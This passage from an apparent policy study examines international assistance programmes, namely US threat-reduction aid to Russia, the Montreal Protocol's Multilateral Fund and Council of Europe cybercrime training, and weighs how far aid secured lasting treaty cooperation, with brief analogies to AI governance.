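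American assistance began as an emergency measure after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with some 30,000 nuclear weapons spread across what became Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. That November the US Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar letting the Pentagon spend $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying those weapons. This grew into the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, for which Congress had authorised just under $9 billion by 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. The rest of the $13 billion went through the Energy Department, which worked on nuclear materials, and the State Department, which supported weapons scientists. William Perry, a former defence secretary, called the programme "defense by other means". Its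 opponents called it foreign aid and suspected that it freed Russian money for new weapons.

### What the money bought

Most of the help was equipment and construction. The United States supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads on trains, more than 26,000 containers for nuclear material, and fences and alarms for storage sites. It built a fortified store for plutonium and uranium at Mayak and helped build a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy nerve agent. The assistance also included training and a centre where American and Russian officers tested security systems together. Contractors, many of them not Russian, did much of the work, which left Russians with the impression that they gained little from the money.

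The Pentagon kept a running count of the results. These are some of the last figures from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), published as the main agreement with Russia was about to expire:

| | Held around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (taken out of service) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
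| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Heavy bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The table doesn't show how many of these weapons would have been dismantled without American help. Russia had already promised deep cuts under START, its 1991 arms treaty with the United States, and many of the missiles were old. But in the 1990s Russia sometimes could not pay its weapons scientists for months at a time, so it would probably have dismantled the weapons more slowly by itself. Chayes and Chayes described this situation, in which a government has made a promise but lacks the means to keep it.

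Some of the money was wasted. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of liquid missile fuel, but in 2002 Russia disclosed that it had used all the fuel to launch space rockets.

### Getting through the gate

Every project in Russia depended on an "umbrella agreement" that the two governments signed in 1992 for seven years and extended in 1999 and 2006. It gave American personnel legal immunities and made Russia liable for almost any accident, even one that an American contractor caused. Without it, the United States could not award new contracts.

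The agreement left open what Americans could see. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead storage sites, but the Russian defence ministry insisted on putting it up itself and made little progress. Alarm equipment the Americans had bought and tested sat unused because Russia would not let them inside the sites to install it. An agreement in February 2003 gave them partial access. At other sites, the Energy Department designed security improvements from photographs and diagrams. The two sides negotiated for more than eight years over how the United States could confirm that the material in the Mayak store came from dismantled warheads. They never agreed, but the store opened in 2006.

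Congress's audit office, the GAO, found reasonable assurance in *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) that recipients were using at least 95 percent of the assistance as intended. Less than 5 percent of it, by value, was in places where Russia restricted access. But such an audit covers only assistance that was delivered. In 2003, the GAO testified in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Russian restrictions had left American agencies unable to help protect substantial portions of Russia's warheads and weapons-usable material. Russia had also failed to pay for running security equipment already in place, so the Energy Department planned to spend another $171 million to maintain it.

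Congress made funding for the plant to destroy nerve agent conditional on the president certifying, among other things, that Russia was being open about its chemical stockpile. Russia lost its certification for the wider programme in the 2002 budget year, partly because Washington doubted its declaration. Congress then let the president waive the conditions on the plant, and kept renewing that power through 2011. The threat to stop paying was never very convincing, because Russia could see that the United States wanted the nerve agent destroyed more than it wanted an honest inventory.

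### Grants for weapons scientists

Russia also had tens of thousands of people who knew how to build such weapons and were suddenly poor. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay these experts to do civilian research. The Russian parliament was not ready to ratify the agreement, so the centre opened in 1994 on a provisional basis, which lasted until Russia left.

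The centre made grants for projects that institutes proposed. By early 2010 it had awarded $836.5 million for 2,702 projects, on subjects from vaccines to fusion power, and had supported more than 70,000 scientists. Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first executive director, counts more than 30,000 former weapons scientists among the participants. Most spent fewer than 50 days a year on the projects and otherwise continued in their usual jobs, some at institutes that still did weapons work. The grants supplemented their salaries but rarely moved anyone out of weapons work.

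Whether the top-up kept scientists from selling their skills abroad is hard to know, but two researchers did at least ask them. Ball and Gerber, in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, surveyed just over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Among those who had received a Western grant the share was 12 percent, against 25 percent among those who had not. Half the sample had received a grant, so each group had about 300 people, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. (The percentages don't quite fit together. Two equal groups at 12 and 25 percent average 18.5, while the reported overall figure is 21.)

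It is less clear that the grants caused the gap. Scientists who seek Western money may already prefer to work with the West, and those who win it may have better prospects at home. The 12 percent of respondents who had applied and been turned down would make a fairer comparison, but the reported figure combines them with people who never applied. Scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western ones. This is evidence against the idea that extra income from any source would have had the same effect, but prior differences between the groups could explain it equally well. The survey also missed the people who mattered most, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. The State Department funded the survey through the programme that the survey was evaluating.

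Institute managers gave a different account a few years later, in a 2007 American audit of similar Energy Department grants that The Moscow Times reported on in 2011. They saw "little danger" of scientists moving to hostile states, and said the money had helped them recruit and keep key staff who might otherwise have gone to the West. If so, the grants were helping to sustain the institutes they were supposed to shrink. Both accounts may be right for their time, because Ball and Gerber did their survey when Iraq still counted as a rogue state, and Russian science had more money by 2007.

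At most, the survey measures the loyalties of individual scientists, and their government made its own decision about the centre.

### How Russia left, 2010 to 2014

In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the science centre, even though relations with Washington were unusually good and the two countries had signed New START that April. Russian officials said the centre had done its job, and the ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate its creation, called it "a little bit outdated". By then Russia held almost $500 billion in currency reserves and was starting a $700 billion military modernisation to run until 2020, or roughly $70 billion a year. The American threat reduction agencies together were spending about $1 billion a year, only part of which went to Russia.

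Money was not the only reason. Russian security agencies had long feared espionage through the centre and resented its tax-free status, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. Schweitzer thinks it mattered most that nobody in the Russian government would champion the centre. The atomic energy ministry had been its patron, but had since become the state corporation Rosatom and was busy with commercial deals. Some officials had come to see the centre as a competitor.

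Two years later Russia declined to renew the umbrella agreement. It objected to bearing all the liability and to letting Americans visit its weapons sites without a matching right in the United States. *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* (Horner and Collina) describes the narrower deal signed on 14 June 2013, three days before the old one expired. Russia would finish destroying its missiles and chemical weapons at its own expense, and its defence ministry would no longer take part. Work with Rosatom on securing nuclear material could continue, and Russia could now bring legal claims over accidents if 90 days of talks failed.

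Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. At a meeting in Moscow that December, Russian officials told the Americans that they wanted no more help at Rosatom's sites. The two sides signed a three-page agreement recording the refusal on 16 December, according to the Boston Globe's account, carried in the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015). The same day, President Obama signed a budget that withheld the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for nuclear security in Russia. Three days later he signed a law barring Pentagon threat reduction money for Russia after the 2015 budget year unless Congress specifically approved it.

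Both sides were withdrawing, but Russia's refusal stopped the work in 2015. American money would have run short only later. Reif (2015), in *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia*, found that roughly $100 million in unspent funds remained available for the Energy Department's work if Moscow agreed to it. Unlike a government that depends on a provider for access to AI models, Russia owned the sites, so it could shut the United States out.

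A little cooperation continued for a while, including the return of Russian-supplied uranium from third countries. In October 2016, Russia suspended its nuclear research agreement with the United States and ended their joint work on converting research reactors to safer fuel (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States*, 2016).

### What remained in Russia

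The destruction of missiles and submarines was permanent, although Russia went on building new ones. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist, judged in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* in January 2015 that security at nuclear sites was "dramatically better" than in the 1990s. According to the same piece, the main upgrades at warhead sites were complete before the defence ministry left, but much of the planned training, testing and maintenance never took place. The Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports that joint upgrades at eight Rosatom sites were still unfinished.

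Russia said it would pay for the remaining work. It could afford to, but it had failed to pay its share of running costs before. Once the Americans lost access, they also lost their best way to check whether the alarms still worked, so any claim that the capacity lasted or decayed is partly a guess.

Professional contacts might also have outlasted the funding. Bunn says that friendships among scientists and engineers had often given the governments a back channel when official relations were stuck. In the 1990s, Russian experts found a bug in American accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records. These contacts were useful, but they were among people who ran laboratories, and they did not prevent any of the decisions by state leaders between 2010 and 2014 that ended the cooperation.

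### Kazakhstan and Ukraine

When Russia gave up the science centre, Kazakhstan offered to take it. Member states initialled the new agreement in June 2015, the Moscow office closed in July, and the centre moved to Astana. ISTC's *Kazakhstan becomes home to International Science and Technology Center* quotes President Nursultan Nazarbayev's "deep gratitude" for the centre's work. Ukraine also kept cooperating. It had worked with the Pentagon on biological safety since 2005. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) notes that in 2014 Russia seized two Ukrainian laboratories that the programme had upgraded. Russia later accused Ukraine of using this partnership to hide a biological weapons programme.

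One reason for the difference is that neither country had a nuclear arsenal left to hide. Both had sent their warheads to Russia in the 1990s and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so American visitors were much less of a threat to their secrets. Both also had less money to replace the help. After 2014, Ukraine clearly needed American support for reasons unrelated to laboratory equipment. With so few countries and so many differences between them, there is no way to tell how much each factor mattered.

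The Clinton administration credited American aid with giving Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a reason to surrender their weapons. All three gave them up, although the United States set aside very different amounts for eliminating their missiles, bombers and launchers, with $590.8 million for Ukraine, $64.6 million for Kazakhstan and $3.3 million for Belarus. Ukraine would have needed more money in any case because it had far more to dismantle. When all three pledged in 1992 to return the warheads, the Pentagon had spent very little of its first $400 million. The promise of help may have mattered, but Ukraine also insisted on security assurances and reactor fuel before it let the warheads go.

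### A finished job or a failed partnership

Thomas Moore, who had worked for Lugar, said in 2013 that the programme "was going to end sometime, and now it has". On this view, it was a response to a collapsing state and could stop once the state had recovered. This view has much to support it. Nunn and Lugar wanted to stop weapons leaking out of a country in chaos, and never promised that Russia would be a lasting friend. Cooperation also continued largely uninterrupted through Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, which led to the suspension of many other joint security programmes. It could therefore survive a serious quarrel while both governments still wanted the work done.

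The unfinished work supports a less flattering reading. The governments had scheduled much of the Rosatom work to run through 2018, so the people in charge did not consider it complete when Russia stopped it. Nunn and Lugar called the decision "short-sighted". In 2013, Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, had said that Russia no longer thought the "meager funds" were worth having foreigners at its most sensitive sites.

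Walker's explanation fits the sequence of events best. Russia left the science centre while relations were warm, so it is hard to blame the whole ending on Ukraine, though the quarrel over Ukraine later ended work that Russia had still been willing to accept in 2013. The programme achieved a great deal while Russia was poor, but once Russia was richer, it had little to lose by leaving. American managers had been working towards that position by training Russians to run the security systems and pressing Moscow to pay for them, as Congress had instructed.

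## The fund that paid developing countries to protect the ozone layer

Russia stopped taking American help once it could afford to do the work itself. Since 1991, developing countries have taken help under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. None has left the treaty, even though several have become much richer in that time.

The Montreal Protocol obliges its members to stop producing and using chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which in the 1980s were in most of the world's refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every UN member, and its office, the Ozone Secretariat, says they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting chemicals. Richer members pay for the phase-out in developing countries through the Multilateral Fund, whose budgets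 from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. The treaty had several other advantages, so its membership and results can't be credited to the money alone.

### Why India and China stayed out

The original treaty gave developing countries more time but very little money. As the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* sets out, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could postpone its cuts by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. India and China did not join on these terms. They had done little to cause the damage to the ozone layer, and both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy a first refrigerator. The substitutes for CFCs were new and expensive, and Western chemical companies controlled most of them.

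Governments met in London in June 1990 to strengthen the treaty. By then its 60 parties accounted for over 90 percent of production and consumption, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Most existing polluters had therefore already joined, and the worry was about future ones. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told delegates that newly industrialising nations needed incentives to industrialise without CFCs. He noted that two of the nations that had not yet joined held more than a third of the world's people.

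Countries at the London meeting agreed on a fund, a promise of access to substitute technology, and a clause linking developing countries' obligations to the help they received. India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. The Indian and Chinese delegates both said they would recommend joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

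The first budget in effect offered the two countries a side payment for joining. Members set the budget at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The cost to donors was low. The pledges in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* came to $53.3 million a year, of which the United States, the largest contributor, owed $13.3 million.

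### Paying the difference

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. *Annex IV* lists converting factories, buying patents and designs, retraining workers, retiring equipment early and, for a limited period, higher running costs. Applicants must choose the most cost-effective option and may have to subtract any savings.

Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs and will spend $200,000 more on chemicals during the transition, but the new process saves $150,000 in electricity. The incremental cost is $1.05 million. If the owner also wants to double the factory's output, the owner pays for that. Covering only the incremental cost limits what donors spend, and negotiators can use invoices to argue over the amount. Because a country gets little beyond its costs, the fund removes a reason to stay out of the treaty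 without making membership lucrative.

A 14-member Executive Committee approves the spending, with seven seats for developing countries and seven for the others. The members chosen in 2024 included China, Cuba and Togo from the first group and the United States, Japan and Sweden from the second. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all members vote, that is ten votes, including at least four from each group. These rules are meant to prevent either donors or recipients from dominating, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*. The American programme in Russia had no such arrangement, and Russian officials could influence it mainly by refusing access.

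The World Bank and three UN agencies carry out most of the fund's projects, but the fund also pays for a small office in nearly every developing member, usually called a national ozone unit. Its staff collect the figures the treaty requires, help write import rules, and arrange training for customs officers and refrigeration technicians. Most of the governments that failed to report in the early 1990s lacked this capacity, and reporting has since become almost universal. The units may also help keep governments in the treaty, although this is hard to measure. They give each government a few officials whose skills are most useful within the treaty and whose jobs depend on continued membership.

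### A condition on the donors

The London negotiators gave developing countries recourse if the help they received was inadequate, whereas donors usually make help conditional on the recipient's good behaviour. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) states that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and on the transfer of technology. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps and still can't meet a target because the help was inadequate may notify the Secretariat. The members must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then they may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

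The clause doesn't automatically release anyone from an obligation, since the members decide what happens next. But it gives recipients leverage over donors, who have the strongest reason to leave in simple models of side payments. Donors who stop paying can expect developing countries to slow their cuts and cite the treaty as their excuse.

The fund's money comes up for renewal every three years. A panel of technical and economic experts estimates how much developing countries will need to meet their coming deadlines, and the members then negotiate the total. In 2002, for example, they agreed on $573 million to help developing countries halve their CFC use by 2005 (UNEP FI, *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%*, 2002).

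### Closing China's CFC factories

By the late 1990s China was the world's biggest producer of CFCs, making roughly 50,000 tonnes a year. In 1999 the fund's Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million in instalments, or about $3 per kilogram of yearly output, to close the whole industry by 2010. The World Bank, which managed the programme, had China's production checked each year against a falling limit, and the instalments depended on the results.

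On 1 July 2007, two and a half years early, China stopped producing CFCs, except for a small amount used in asthma inhalers. The funding agreement was well designed in that donors settled the whole sum in advance, so China did not have to rely on a new promise each year, and paid it out as the cuts took place. But the early finish is also a reason to be cautious about crediting the fund, because it suggests that closing the factories had become easier than the negotiators expected. Substitutes were on the market by then, and China faced a 2010 treaty deadline in any case.

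Current projects are mostly much smaller. Many of them concern hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigeration and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. Members agreed to cut HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The fund has approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million each, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all parties have met their first targets. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that some companies in one such programme in Brazil are converting further product lines with their own money. UNIDO, which runs the programme, presents this as a success, and it may be one if the funded conversions taught the companies what was possible. But these companies might have converted their first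 product lines without funding too.

Evaluations of the Multilateral Fund have not settled this. The consultancy ICF, which reviewed the fund for its members in 2012, judged it efficient and found that its projects had eliminated more of the chemicals than planned. But comparing results with the plan can't show what countries would have done without the money. The fund has since adopted a policy that separates evaluation from routine monitoring and assigns evaluation to a dedicated officer with more independence.

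### The ban on trade with outsiders

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from January 1990 and stop exporting to them from January 1993, and a ban on importing products containing CFCs was to follow. A non-member could avoid the ban only by showing that it complied in full anyway. The London text extended the restrictions to later amendments by treating a member that rejects the controls on a particular chemical as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

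For a small country that imported all its CFCs, this reversed the usual incentive to stay out. Outside the treaty, it would lose its legal supply in 1993, while as a member it could keep buying for years under the grace period and then receive money to switch. Lay (2008), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, credits the treaty's trade restrictions with bringing in reluctant states and discouraging free riding, given that enough countries took part.

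The treaty's history offers a rough way to separate the threat from the money:

| | Money from the fund | Trade ban on outsiders | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | None yet | Import ban just begun | 60 parties, with India and China outside |
| India and China, 1991–1992 | Available | In force | Both joined |
| South Korea, 1992 | Not eligible | In force | Joined |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016–2026 | Available | Begins in 2033 | 176 of 198 parties ratified |

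South Korea's use of ozone-depleting chemicals per person was too high for it to qualify for help, but it exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, so a trade ban could have hurt it badly. This suggests that the threat of a ban mattered more than the money in its decision to join the treaty. India and China had home markets large enough to support their own CFC factories, which made a ban easier to bear, and their delegates changed position at the meeting that created the fund, which suggests that the money mattered more to them. Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria had all joined before the fund existed, although some of them may have expected one.

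allAfrica reports that nearly 89 percent of parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment, about six years before its trade ban starts. This looks like the best evidence that funding can secure cooperation without the threat of trade restrictions, but governments know the ban is coming, and a country that wants to sell air conditioners in the 2030s has good reason to ratify early. Governments also already had national ozone units, whose staff knew how to apply for the next round of grants.

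In Barrett's account of the ozone treaty, the trade restrictions stopped countries from free-riding, and the payments made joining worthwhile for poorer ones. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty would also have to enforce both participation and compliance. A trade restriction might do this, but Barrett warns that a powerful one may lack credibility and legitimacy. The fund probably made the ozone treaty's trade restrictions more legitimate. A poor country can reasonably object to a ban that punishes it for being unable to afford new technology, but the objection is much weaker once others have offered to pay.

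Members have also combined money with pressure on a state that had already joined the treaty. Russia was too industrialised to use the Multilateral Fund, and in 1995 it warned that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members supported grants to Russia from a separate body, the Global Environment Facility, on condition that it reported its progress, and they restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia ended production in 2000, after foreign donors had paid to close its plants. Unlike in the dispute over nerve agent, the donors could restrict trade as well as withhold their own money.

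### An easier problem than most

Even with both instruments, the treaty might have failed if cutting CFCs had been as costly as cutting fossil fuels. Replacing CFCs cost far less than many people had predicted. Only a few chemical companies made CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate, and some of those companies expected to profit from selling the substitutes. DuPont, the leading American producer, sent observers to the London meeting, as did an Indian and a South Korean chemical company.

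The science was also clear by then. The head of the World Meteorological Organization told the London delegates that CFCs had caused the ozone losses over Antarctica, and that ozone was declining over the populated middle latitudes of both hemispheres too. Delegates agreed that the ozone layer was in danger, but disagreed about deadlines and money.

The United States, the largest donor, had almost no incentive to free-ride. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans about $21 billion in the long run and bring them more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. By the same estimates, the benefits of cutting CFCs would have been many times the cost even if the United States had acted alone. Unlike a state in the ten-state example, a country in this position will restrain itself whatever others do, and will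 gladly pay them to do the same.

The fund can therefore be credited with only part of the 99.5 percent phase-out. Rich countries used most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, so most of the reduction took place in countries that received nothing from the fund. The narrower case for the fund is still strong, because it is the most likely reason that India and China joined so early, before their factories had grown much larger, and it gave weak administrations the means to report and enforce. Without the trade ban, however, only goodwill could have kept a country in the treaty once it had converted its factories and spent the grant.

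### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Members had reported almost no production since 2010, so somebody was making it illegally. Campaigners and journalists soon found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China.

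China had received $150 million to close its CFC factories and more than $50 million to remove CFC-11 from its foam industry. The money closed the factories that the government knew about, but it did not give China an inspection system that could find small, hidden ones years later, when a shortage of legal chemicals made cheating profitable.

China denied that the problem was as large as the measurements suggested, but it raided factories, prosecuted some of the people involved and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the rise. The speed of the recovery suggests that the government cared about its standing in the treaty or feared the consequences of inaction, but nobody can tell how much the fund contributed to either. The fund contributed little to the detection, which depended on a few air-monitoring stations that scientists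 ran for research. Detection also depended on CFC-11 leaving a trace in the atmosphere that no government can hide, whereas a secretly trained AI model leaves no comparable trace.

A similar discrepancy now exists for HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that factories release when they make a refrigerant. Emissions remain well above what countries report, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes how to deal with such gaps as one of the more contentious issues on the agenda. When the members met again in Kigali in November 2026, they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Potential hosts worried about legal liability and control over their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). After more than three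 decades of assistance, members are still much more willing to accept grants than monitoring that might reveal their violations.

### A smaller budget for 2027 to 2029

The same meeting set the fund's next budget at $695 million, down from $965 million. Only $360 million of the $695 million is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years. The expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the members agreed to roughly 40 to 55 percent of the estimate.

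This could mean that the donors are losing interest, but they may be offering less because a third of the last budget went unspent, which would be reasonable. The campaign group EIA reported that in 2025 the United States argued that the last budget was too high and that the Executive Committee would probably approve little more than half of it. The United States has also proposed reclassifying China as a developed country, which would bring China's deadlines forward and end its right to the fund's money.

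For now, every country belongs to the treaty, but the funding cuts will hit some developing countries just as their HFC limits begin to tighten. Any of them that misses a target can invoke the clause that developing countries won in London and cite the treaty's own experts' estimate of the funding shortfall.

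## Training tied to treaty obligations in cybercrime and customs

The ozone fund paid mostly for new equipment in factories. Two other treaties rely mainly on training officials to meet treaty obligations, such as preserving a suspect's emails for a foreign prosecutor or telling an importer which forms to fill in. The Council of Europe trains police, judges and lawmakers partly to bring their countries into its convention on cybercrime. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on customs procedures, countries join first, and poorer ones can delay some duties until they have the help they need.

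### How a state joins the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Parties must outlaw hacking, computer fraud and similar offences, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. Each party keeps a contact point that foreign police can reach at any hour. Parties benefit considerably from this cooperation because their own police need foreign help when, for example, a suspect has used a foreign email service.

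The states that negotiated the convention (the Council of Europe's members, Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States) can sign and ratify it. Every other state needs an invitation, and the Council's *Benefits of acceding* lists the steps. The government first produces a law or draft law showing that it already applies the convention's rules or is likely to. Its foreign minister then writes to the Council to express interest. If the existing parties agree, the Council invites the state, which completes its own legal procedures and deposits a formal document of accession.

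A state therefore does much of the work before it becomes a member, often with the Council's help in drafting, and it gets more help once it is invited to join. Seychelles took part in the Council's training before it was invited in 2025, and the invitation gave it observer status on the convention's committee and access to further support, according to CADE's *Seychelles invited to join Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*. Invitations now usually last five years, and states are not obliged to accept them. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists thirteen as open in June 2026, and Trinidad and Tobago's was due to lapse that October.

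### The office in Bucharest

The Council runs its training from an office in Bucharest, which opened in 2014 in rooms the Romanian government provides rent-free. In its activity report for 2025, the Council of Europe (2026) lists 47 staff and seven projects with combined multi-year budgets of €40.8 million. The European Union is the main donor. The office counts 294 activities for the year, but the projects' own totals add up to 401, presumably because several projects can share one event.

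The office gives lawmakers legal assessments and help with drafting. Recipients in 2025 included Benin, Ghana, Malawi and Malaysia. Police learn to trace cryptocurrency and analyse malicious software, and they practise responding to simulated ransomware attacks. The office also supports investigations. In one operation in Asia, officers worked through more than 33,000 images and videos and identified cases involving 136 children and 70 suspects. For judges and prosecutors, the office trains national trainers and helps judicial academies add courses on electronic evidence, so that the teaching can continue after a project ends.

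Most of these skills are just as useful outside the convention. By the end of 2025, 134 states had computer crime laws that matched the convention's offences, up from 70 in 2013. Only 81 were parties, so at least 53 had adopted the offences without joining. A state that stays out mainly lacks the contact network, the other parties' duty to assist, a say in the committee, and priority for further training.

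### Whether training brought the new members in

The convention had 41 parties in 2013, the year before the office opened, and 82 by May 2026, when Papua New Guinea joined. It had gained its first 41 parties in about twelve years, so the pace has hardly changed since the office opened. But the early parties were mostly European states that had helped write the text, while recent ones include Benin, Kiribati and Vanuatu. Keeping up the same pace among countries that had no part in the negotiations and have far fewer lawyers may be an achievement for the office.

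The projects' own results don't show how much of this is due to training. Cybil Portal's *GLACY (Global Action Cybercrime)* credits the first global project, which ran from 2013 to 2016 in seven priority countries, with contributing to four later accessions. Its successor, GLACY+, had a budget of €18.9 million. A Council of Europe leaflet on the results from 2016 to 2024 reports 25 new parties to the convention, and also that the work reached 129 countries, about two thirds of the world's countries. Because the work reached so many countries, almost any new party would have had some contact with the training.

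States also select themselves for help. The current project, GLACY-e, concentrates on countries that, in the Council of Europe's description, are already parties or have asked to join and been invited, so their wish to join came before most of the help. The Council's own report says only that support "preceded" the 2025 accessions, and it attributes the growing interest since 2022 partly to a new protocol on electronic evidence and the negotiation of a rival treaty at the United Nations.

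No published evaluation seems to separate the effect of training from a state's prior wish to join. One could compare states that asked for help at about the same time but received it in different years because of limited staff or money. Without such a comparison, the most plausible claim is that help with drafting sped up accession for states that already wanted to join. A state can't get an invitation without at least a draft law, and a small justice ministry may take years to write one.

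In one reported case, the office helped change a government's mind. Institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina had concerns about the new protocol. According to the Council, practitioners argued for it with the project's support, and the country signed in November 2025. This is the provider's account of its own work, but it suggests that training, as well as building skills, could create officials who argue for an agreement inside their own government.

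The protocol is a harder test than the convention, because it lets investigators in one country deal directly with internet companies in another. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. By June 2026 it had four, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia, and 30 parties to the convention had not signed it. Lack of capacity can't be the whole reason, since the EU's members have plenty of lawyers and a €2.2 million project to help them. Slow parliaments may account for some of the delay. Still, Downs and colleagues would expect states to accept training more readily than a duty that gives foreign police more reach.

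### Trained states and the rival treaty

Russia, which never joined the Budapest Convention, had long wanted a United Nations treaty in its place. The UN General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The ceremony drew 71 states and the European Union, according to the United Nations, but not the United States, which told The Record it was still reviewing the text. The treaty takes effect 90 days after its fortieth ratification. By late April 2026 it had three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

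The Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Extended (GLACY)+* lists 20 countries that received sustained help. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the convention's signatories, so we can check whether those 20 countries signed.

| Group of states | Size | Signed the UN treaty by late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
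| GLACY+ countries | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Joined the Budapest Convention since December 2023 | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Invited to join it, June 2026 | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| All Budapest parties, June 2026 | 82 | 33 (40%) |
| All other states | about 113 | 42 (37%) |

Belonging to the Budapest Convention made almost no difference to whether a state signed the UN treaty. The countries with the most training signed at nearly twice the general rate. Training may not be the reason, because the Council of Europe had picked many of them as regional leaders on cybercrime, and such states tend to join most initiatives. But the training clearly did not commit them to the Budapest Convention alone.

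The training probably didn't need to keep states out of the UN treaty. A state can belong to both treaties, and France, Spain and Britain also signed the new one. The UN text is mostly adapted from the Budapest Convention and two older UN treaties. To keep the texts consistent, the Bucharest office had helped pay for experts to attend the negotiations from states that had joined the Budapest Convention or been invited to join. If this worked as the Council says, the trained states were more useful as allies in writing the rival treaty than they would have been if they had stayed away. Governments that accept AI training from one bloc may likewise see no reason to stay out of a rival body.

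Azerbaijan, one of the first three states to ratify the UN treaty, is also a party to the Budapest Convention, and its investigators were still attending the office's courses in 2025. Despite years of assistance, Burkina Faso is one of only two GLACY+ countries that have not joined the Budapest Convention. The other, Timor-Leste, has an open invitation to join, but Burkina Faso does not. Soldiers took power in Burkina Faso in 2022, and the country later signed the UN treaty on the day it opened for signature. This is a single case, but testing whether cooperation lasts requires shocks like that coup.

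The UN treaty has its own chapter on technical assistance, so it could also become a source of training. The Bucharest office depends on donors for nearly all its funding. The United States told the Council on 28 January 2025 that it was pausing its funding, and lifted the pause on 13 March. Four states still joined the convention that year, but a six-week pause is too short to show what members would do if the training stopped. A longer test may be coming, because the Council has not secured funding beyond 2026 for the project that supports new accessions and the convention's committee.

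### Customs duties that wait for help

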